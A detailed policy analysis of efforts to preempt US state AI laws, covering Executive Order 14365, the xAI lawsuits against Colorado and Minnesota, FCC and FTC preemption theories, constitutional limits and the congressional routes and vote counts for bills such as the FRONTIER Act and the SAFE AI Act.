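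Congress could also divide a single subject between federal and state law. For incident reports, it could set one national form and deadline, since a state gains little from a slightly different version. For audits, it could let states cover developers that fall below the federal thresholds, such as the company with $600 million in revenue. The largest developers would then have one set of audit rules.

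## Attempts to override state laws without Congress

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws without an act of Congress. If it succeeded, Republicans would have little reason to accept federal duties on developers in exchange for preemption, and Democrats would have more reason to settle before the state laws disappeared. So far the administration has discouraged some state legislators and backed Elon Musk's xAI in lawsuits against two states, but it has not won a ruling that any state AI law is preempted.

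### What the order told each agency to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order lists three complaints about state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It then assigns tasks to several parts of the federal government.

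| Task | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Began on January 9 |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not out by June 22 |
| Commerce Department: a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Not out by June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No deadline yet on June 22, because there was no list |
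| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a policy statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; still a proposal in late November |
| White House advisers: a recommendation to Congress | None | The framework of March 20, 2026 |

Most of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list. The order doesn't define "onerous," but the list had to include any law that requires models to alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Justice Department could then sue over the listed laws, and other agencies could use the list to decide which states to deny money. Jung pointed out in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, and that Commerce's delay had left the FCC waiting.

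The order cannot displace a state law by itself, because it is not one of the federal laws that the Supremacy Clause makes supreme. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that principle to a memorandum in which President George W. Bush instructed state courts to review the convictions of Mexican citizens whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. An international court had ruled in the prisoners' favor, but the justices held that the memorandum did not bind Texas. Days after Trump signed the AI order, Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

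Presidents have slightly more power to override state laws in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court let presidential agreements with European governments displace a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. The administration might try a similar argument for AI, since it often describes AI as a race with China. But it has no international agreement that state chatbot or hiring rules would disrupt. The order's drafters seem to have understood the limits of presidential power, since they told agencies to act only as "applicable law" allows.

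### The Colorado lawsuit

The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The task force's first case began on April 9, 2026, when xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order had singled out for criticism. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement. The court's order is poor evidence that the law was unconstitutional, because the state had already agreed not to enforce it, though Jung counts this as the task force's first win.

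Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on xAI's or the department's arguments. A challenge to the new notice rules would have to be quite different. It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to the change. Businesses had wanted a weaker law long before xAI sued, but legislators passed the replacement within weeks of the federal government joining the case, and the prospect of a long court fight probably helped persuade some of them.

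Jung also explains why the department can't easily repeat this across the country. Each lawsuit challenges one law, and the challenger must prove it invalid. In Colorado the department could join a challenge by a company that the law would have regulated. Such a company can usually show that a law would harm it, but the federal government may find it harder to show its own injury if no federal statute is at stake.

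The department has since set up a second AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI rather than suing states over their laws (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The next big case concerned a much more popular law, Minnesota's HF 1606, which only one state legislator voted against. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

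xAI sued in late July, and the Justice Department supported it in August with a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its view without joining the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department relied on the executive order and warned states against "excessive measures" that could harm national and economic security. It also objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part is broader than the federal one. On the department's reading, the state law would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not.

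That example fairly criticizes how Minnesota drafted its law. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the free-speech group FIRE also thought some of the wording went too far. But the example does not show that federal law preempts Minnesota's. States often regulate more than Congress does, and they may do so unless Congress has ruled it out.

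Section 8 of the order barred White House advisers from recommending that Congress preempt lawful state protections for children, but the order puts no such limit on the task force. The Justice Department could therefore oppose a state law that Congress, following the White House's recommendations, might have left alone. Minnesota's attorney general cited an estimate that xAI's Grok had generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children.

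The courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists the First Amendment as xAI's only legal ground. On July 31 and again on September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He left the free-speech question undecided. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court paused enforcement on October 2 while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

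xAI has stopped the law for now, but it has not established anything that would help challenge California's or New York's frontier laws. Even a final victory would rest on free speech grounds, and the executive order would not have contributed to it.

### Broadband money

The order also directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the BEAD broadband program, to deny "non-deployment funds" to states with onerous AI laws. These funds are the money left over after states have paid for building networks. About $21 billion of the program's $42 billion remained in September 2026, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

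A second instruction, which could reach much further, required all federal agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could get the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period. If enough states signed, these agreements would give the administration something close to a moratorium.

The broadband condition has moved slowly. NTIA administrator Arielle Roth promised guidance on the delayed money "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September, NTIA released some of the money for new construction and said further guidance was not coming right away. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of the month to learn how they could use all of the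 money.

A state that lost money would have a good case in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In addition, an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized. A federal appeals court relied on that principle in 2018, when it held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without Congress's approval.

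The BEAD statute does not mention AI laws, but it lets the head of NTIA approve uses of the money that serve the program's goals. The administration could argue that this authority includes deciding which state policies would undermine those goals, which may be why the order requires the funding notice to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband. The connection between AI laws and broadband is weak. For example, Connecticut's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI does not raise the cost of running fiber to rural homes.

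A state would surely also cite the similar broadband condition that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill, although courts are cautious about inferring Congress's intent from failed proposals.

California's dispute over other BEAD conditions suggests how such a case could begin. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that if the state took its $1.42 billion grant, it could not enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money in November but disputed the conditions. According to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, it still wants to enforce its rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and on carriers of last resort, which must offer phone service to everyone in their area. Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed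 by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) indicates that the agency did not back down. Although this dispute does not concern AI laws, it shows that the administration will use broadband money to bargain over state regulation, and that a large state may take the money while disputing the terms.

### The FCC's inquiry

The FCC was already considering state AI laws when Trump signed the order. In an inquiry into obstacles to telephone and internet networks, it had asked whether state or local limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" companies from providing wireline telecommunications services. The wording closely follows section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that have this effect. Some commenters urged the FCC to use that power against AI laws.

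On December 19, 2025, 23 attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide, as Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* recounts. Most were Democrats, but the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah also signed. They argued that AI covers a wide range of information services that the FCC has no authority to regulate. They also said that none of the kinds of state law at risk, including rules on deepfakes, scams and the use of AI to set rents, was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks.

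The attorneys general have the better argument. A duty to publish a safety plan does not stop anyone from offering phone service, though the FCC could preempt other state AI laws, such as a ban on using AI to route phone calls. Case law also supports the attorneys general, because the FCC generally can't stop states from regulating a service that it can't regulate itself. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to block all state net neutrality rules after the agency had given up most of its own authority over broadband.

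The order's other task for the FCC, a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, has the same weakness, because Congress would probably have to give the FCC power over AI developers first. If it were lawful, such a standard would be the most direct threat to the three frontier laws, since it could cover much of what they require.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies that steer their models toward undisclosed aims instead of those users reasonably expect. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this idea to state law, arguing that an act like Colorado's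 appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The FTC considers such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, expecting the ranking to reflect only how well each person is likely to do the job. The developer, worried about a state discrimination law, adjusts the software so that applicants of different races rank equally well on average, and doesn't tell the employer. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived its customer, and the state law would not excuse it.

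The FTC also weakens its own argument by allowing that a developer may not be deceiving anyone if it tells customers about the adjustment prominently enough. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes this disclosure as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's. If a company can obey both laws by adding a notice, it is hard to see why the state law must be preempted. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, but that branch of conflict preemption is less predictable.

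"Truthful" is also an awkward word for a prediction. Software trained on a company's past hiring may underrate women because the company's managers did, and correcting the scores would then make them more accurate.

EPIC (2026) told the FTC that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the FTC could not displace state laws that Congress had left in place. It added that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the agency would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF also worried that such vague rules would let officials informally pressure AI companies.

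Earlier cases mostly support the critics on preemption. In 1990, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC rule that would have overridden state restrictions on optometrists, because Congress had not clearly given the agency power over states acting as governments. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. A policy statement has less legal force than the optometry rule, since it only explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind courts.

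The FTC's proposed policy statement also came almost four months late, after Colorado had replaced the law it was supposed to address, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, also reported that the rules at the center of the proposal were gone. The FTC's summary, which appears in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), names Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example. But a company can send the notices the revised act requires without changing how its model scores anyone.

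The statement could still have some effect if the FTC adopts it. A company that fears an investigation may stop adjusting its software for bias before any court rules on the FTC's theory, even where a state law encourages such adjustments.

### What the Constitution might do to state laws

Courts can strike down state AI laws on grounds unrelated to the executive order, including that an existing federal statute preempts them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That reasoning may not help an AI developer, since its own model produces the content.

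The executive order puts more weight on interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Supporters of preemption argue that a state breaks the rule when it in effect decides how a developer trains a model for the whole country.

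*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state produces hardly any pork but buys about 13% of what the country eats, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers also said that pork from many farms is mixed during processing, and that they would have to change how they raised pigs nationwide. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, refusing to treat a state law as invalid merely because it affects how businesses operate in other states.

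An AI developer that sells one model in all fifty states is in much the same position as the pork producers. Its case against California's SB 53 might be weaker than theirs, because several of the leading developers are based in California and the law treats them the same as developers elsewhere, and because publishing a safety plan costs far less than rebuilding barns.

Developers can still make this argument, though, because most of the justices in *Ross* were willing to weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits in other cases. A developer would have a better chance if two states made incompatible demands on how it trained a model, or if a state tried to regulate a sale that had no connection to that state. None of the three frontier laws clearly creates either situation.

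The First Amendment is probably a bigger threat to state disclosure rules. States can usually require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they have less freedom to make companies express opinions on controversial subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and misinformation.

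A developer could compare that law to SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks that experts dispute. California could answer that each company chooses its own risk thresholds and only has to describe what it does. Incident reports would be easier to defend because they are mostly factual and go to the government. xAI has already challenged California's training data law, AB 2013. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law forced it to speak and exposed its trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

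Companies that want a national standard take a risk if they challenge California's safety frameworks under the First Amendment. The amendment restricts Congress as well as the states, so a ruling against those frameworks could also endanger the very similar ones in the FRONTIER Act. A victory under the dormant Commerce Clause would not, because that doctrine limits only the states.

### Who needs a statute more

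The administration's threats have sometimes worked even when its legal position was weak. MultiState reports that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026, although the Commerce Department had not yet published its list. In Utah, a one-sentence White House letter helped kill Fiefia's bill. A legislator who is unsure about an AI bill may not want to risk federal money for it.

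States were nonetheless regulating AI more by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. Pressure that stops Virginia and Utah but not Illinois makes state laws less uniform, while companies say they want more uniformity.

An override without Congress would also be temporary. The next president could revoke the order in January 2029, and a later FTC could withdraw the policy statement. A company deciding how to train and release models for the next five years can't rely on either. Supporters of preemption therefore need Congress more than defenders of state laws do.

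Defenders of state laws also have something to lose by waiting. Minnesota passed its law almost unanimously but could enforce it for only two months before the appeals court intervened. A federal statute that expressly protected stronger state laws would not stop First Amendment challenges like xAI's, but it would take away most of the administration's preemption arguments and make it much harder to withhold money from states for having such laws.

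## The bills and votes through which preemption could pass

A lasting override of state AI laws has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid or overcome a veto by President Trump. Democrats won both chambers in November by wide margins, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. They will still need Republican votes to pass almost any AI law, because ending a Senate filibuster or overriding a veto takes more than a simple majority.

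### How many votes a bill needs

The House passes bills by simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then a simple majority to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote.

A united Democratic caucus of 55 senators would still need five Republicans to end a filibuster and 12 to override a veto. For each Democrat who votes no, it would need one more Republican in both cases. A Democratic House majority of 240 could pass a bill without Republican votes but would need 50 Republicans to override a veto.

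The filibuster also protects state laws, because any 41 senators can block a preemption bill. That is why Republicans turned to reconciliation in 2025. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

### The committees that would handle a bill

A reintroduced FRONTIER Act would probably go back to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Frank Pallone would likely chair Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on Science, would be in line to chair Science. Energy and Commerce matters more because the Speaker can limit how long the Science Committee keeps the bill.

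Four of the bill's six sponsors (Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin and Peters) sit on Energy and Commerce, where they can amend and vote on it. None of the sponsors of its main House rival, the SAFE AI Act, sits on the committee, and their ideas may end up as amendments to another bill. One of these sponsors, Don Beyer, says they are seeking advice on the text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

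If Pallone never scheduled a vote, supporters could try a discharge petition, which can force a bill onto the House floor once 218 members sign it. Republicans who want a federal ceiling could in theory join with the Democrats who have supported one. But those Democrats would be defying their own leaders, and the bill would still have to pass the Senate.

If Democrats controlled the Senate, Maria Cantwell would probably chair the Commerce Committee. She opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That leaves room for a deal on a stronger standard. In a September floor speech, she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards." The FRONTIER Act's audits and licensed verifiers might meet part of that demand.

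Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, is calling for a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 and let it send bills to the floor of either chamber, a power that joint committees normally lack. An AI committee with that power would take AI legislation away from Cantwell's and Pallone's committees, and chairs seldom give up such an important subject willingly. A joint committee that could only hold hearings would be easier to create but would not change who controls a preemption bill.

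The nuclear comparison is also awkward for defenders of state laws. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new plants, but only because it accepted that the state was worried about their cost. If Congress followed that model for AI, states might lose their frontier laws and keep only AI laws with a purpose other than safety.

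Representatives Beyer, George Whitesides of California and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but it could help Democrats find the Republican votes they need.

### The bills that deal with state law

Two House plans from November 19, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, would preserve stronger state laws. Several other bills could return in the new Congress.

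| Bill | Main backers | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee; Trahan now wants a floor |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Floor | Discussion draft |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Would override state AI laws; exact scope unknown | No published text; talks stalled in September |
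| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Preempts state laws on certain subjects | Discussion draft |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388) | Baumgartner | Five-year moratorium | In committee |
| SANDBOX Act | Cruz | None | In committee |
| GUARDRAILS Act | Beyer and other Democrats | Leaves them in force and repeals Executive Order 14365 | In committee |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published a discussion draft on December 2, less than two weeks after their outline, according to Targeted News Service. They call it the most comprehensive AI safety bill so far. Along with safety frameworks and incident reports, it would include civil penalties, and Maloy says it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Because the bill is only a draft, the end of this Congress will not set it back much.

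John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, had been working on a different bargain with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary might have been able to ask a company for proof of these precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could have challenged the decision in federal court, Stan reported.

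These terms came from aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, not from a published bill. If the account is accurate, some of the most powerful Republicans in Congress were considering federal powers beyond the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, in exchange for overriding state laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test them, while Cruz focused on biological and nuclear threats. On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered this bill the most likely to produce action in 2026. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by September 29 the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

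In the new Senate, Thune will lead the minority, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, probably to Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations. Klobuchar and Blackburn ran for governor this year, in Minnesota and Tennessee respectively, so their proposals may need new sponsors.

Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, along with most state laws on digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. It also contains child safety rules and a duty of care, so it offers more in return for preemption than the 2025 moratorium did. But it covers so many subjects that negotiators are more likely to borrow parts of it than to adopt it whole.

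H.R. 5388 is much closer to the moratorium. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would bar states for five years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. Democratic committee chairs have no reason to take it up.

Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which often comes up in discussions of preemption, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. It would not displace any state law, so a company with a waiver would still have to comply with Colorado's and California's laws. Cruz could combine it with a preemption clause, but Democrats would then have to accept both fewer state rules and weaker federal ones.

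Trump is very unlikely to sign the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal his own executive order, so the bill may be more useful to Democrats as something to ask for in negotiations over another bill.

Some Republicans also support federal safeguards that do not depend on preemption. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

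### Larger bills that could carry a clause

Supporters have tried attaching preemption to larger bills because members who dislike the clause may still vote for the bill to pass the rest of it. This works best with a bill that Congress cannot easily abandon.

Preemption could pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. After each chamber writes its version, a small group of negotiators drafts a compromise, which the House and Senate usually vote on without changes. A clause added at this stage never needs a separate vote. The senior Democrats on the two Armed Services committees, which lead the process, are Adam Smith of Washington and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If they become chairs in January, they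 will be able to keep preemption out of the next bill or insist on a floor. The final text of that bill probably would not be ready until late 2027.

Spending bills usually move faster. The rules of both chambers discourage new policy in them, but Congress can waive those rules, and its leaders often attach unrelated bills to large spending packages. In April 2024, for example, a foreign aid package included the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

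An ordinary spending bill would be more useful to Democrats than to supporters of preemption. Congress can use it to stop an agency from spending money on a particular activity for a year, but a ban on state laws would need permanent language. Democrats could use the bill to bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws, and the Commerce Department from withholding broadband money from states that have them. Trump would have to accept those limits or risk a government shutdown. The limits would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress would have to renew them every year.

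In March, the White House and House Republicans favored attaching preemption to a children's online safety package. Such bills can be very popular. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a children's privacy bill together by 91 to 3 in 2024, though the House never voted on the package. Stan reported that Cruz also gave child safety priority when he canceled a committee vote on AI before the August recess.

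But children's safety is also the subject on which support for keeping state laws is strongest. A bill that added federal protections for children while blocking state rules on frontier models might attract some members who rejected the moratorium. If it also blocked state rules on chatbots for children, parents' groups and Republican governors would object again. And once Democrats control both chambers, they can bring a popular children's bill to a vote without adding preemption.

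Reconciliation is the only one of these routes that avoids the filibuster. The Byrd Rule limits it to budgetary provisions unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, but Cruz's broadband condition qualified as budgetary in 2025, and the same approach might work again.

Republicans will lose the reconciliation route in January, because it starts with a budget resolution that both chambers have to adopt. Democrats could use reconciliation to fund a federal testing office, but they could not easily use it to make developers hire auditors, because that requirement would have little effect on the budget. Trump could also veto any reconciliation bill they passed.

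### The last weeks of the 119th Congress

Republicans control both chambers until January 3 and could pass preemption through a defense or spending bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was further behind on spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's use on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

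No public campaign to attach preemption to either bill has emerged, unlike in November 2025, when Trump and Scalise openly called for it. A late attempt is still possible, since negotiators work on the final texts in private. But Republicans would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats who dislike the terms can wait a few weeks until they have a stronger position. The backlash against Anthropic's draft bill in October also showed that safety groups would fight a deal that offered too little in return for preemption.

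Democrats who want to act before January risk a pocket veto. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns during that period and prevents him from returning the bill, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. A federal floor passed in the last days of December could fail this way even if two-thirds of both chambers supported it.

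### Campaign money and public opinion

Both sides of the preemption debate spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports a national AI framework, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, built a rival network called Public First. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

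*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the groups that favor safety rules did well. It also concludes that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Bernie Sanders called AI a major campaign issue across the country, while Smith describes it as rarely the main one. Both can be right, since candidates can talk about AI a lot without it deciding many votes.

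The results should make members less afraid of industry money. They are weaker evidence of what voters think about state laws, because in a year this good for Democrats, a group could build a strong record by backing Democrats who would have won anyway. These groups also spend money outside elections. Roll Call reported in June that Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, remains pessimistic and told followers that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it," according to Newsweek.

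In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, more than half of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies. Those answers might help a candidate who calls a weak federal law a favor to the industry, but they do not measure support for preemption.

Polls about preemption itself would need careful wording. Preemption sounds tidy when respondents are offered a choice between one national standard and fifty different sets of rules, but reckless when they are asked whether Congress should stop states from protecting children. Neither wording describes the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules on catastrophic risk and leave child safety laws alone. A fair question would have to specify which state laws would be preempted and what federal rules would replace them, and many respondents would be hearing about both for the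 first time.

### A narrow bargain

One path to enactment is a revised FRONTIER Act that keeps its narrow ceiling on state rules and adds stronger federal powers. LawAI argued that a bill along these lines, with narrower preemption than the June draft, would be "an excellent first step." It would have to get through several people who want different things:

1. Obernolte and Trahan would have to agree on a text. She now wants a floor, so he would have to offer her something to accept a ceiling again, such as federal authority to order developers to fix weak safeguards.
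2. Pallone would have to schedule a committee vote, and Democratic leaders would have to allow a floor vote that divided their party. If nearly all Republicans supported the bill, it could reach 218 votes even with most Democrats against it.
3. Cantwell would have to decide that the federal standard was strong enough for her to give up some state authority.
4. Sixty senators would have to vote to end debate. If 20 members of a 55-member Democratic caucus refused, the other 35 would need 25 Republicans.
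5. Trump would have to sign the bill or let it become law without his signature.

Trump is the hardest of these to predict. He wants preemption, but in September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Roll Call reported. Speaker Mike Johnson said around the same time that AI companies could "self-regulate." To get preemption through a bill, Trump would also have to accept federal duties he has dismissed as unnecessary.

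The Senate talks suggest Trump might accept them anyway. Thune and Cruz were willing to discuss a duty of care and a power to block models, and they would have had little reason to spend months on a bill they were certain he would veto. Thom Tillis, the retiring North Carolina Republican who cast the only vote for the 2025 moratorium, rejected Trump's "hoax" label. He suggested that companies write rules for themselves first and that Congress then put some of them into law. His proposal is considerably weaker than what Cantwell wants, but it is still federal regulation.

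This bargain is most likely to fail over the preemption clause. A clause narrow enough for Cantwell to accept will leave Colorado's law on automated decisions and Connecticut's chatbot rules in place, and the White House may decide it is getting too little. Each subject added to the clause would probably win over some Republicans and lose some Democrats.

### A federal floor

The other path is a bill that would let states go further than federal law, such as the SAFE AI Act or Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. House Democrats could pass it without Republican votes if they voted together, and Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, could support it.

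A federal floor would be much harder to pass in the Senate. Hawley is an obvious Republican to approach, because he fought the 2025 moratorium and wants mandatory federal testing. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also favors state legislation, but he may not want new federal duties if he wants to leave AI to the states. Many of the Republicans who are open to federal rules, such as Cruz and Thune, want preemption in return. So far, Maloy is the clearest example in either chamber of a Republican who accepts federal rules without demanding preemption. Even with a united Democratic caucus of 55, at least five Republican senators would have to do the same to reach sixty votes.

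Trump would then have a strong reason to veto the bill, since it would add federal rules and leave the state ones alone. With 240 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, an override would need votes from 50 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. Public support for guardrails might persuade some of them, particularly after another serious accident, but Maloy's name on a draft is little evidence that 50 House Republicans would vote to override.

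Attaching the floor to the defense bill would improve the floor's chances of passing. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted to override to protect military pay and programs rather than to take a position on internet law, and the same motive could lead them to support a defense bill that included an AI floor. But they would first have to let the floor into the bill, and Republican senators could then filibuster it.

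If neither side can get the preemption clause it wants, Congress could pass federal duties without addressing state laws. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program and Lieu's kill switch could both work this way. This would spare Republicans a vote for a floor and Democrats a vote for a ceiling. State laws would stay in force unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal law, so judges would decide how much state law to displace.
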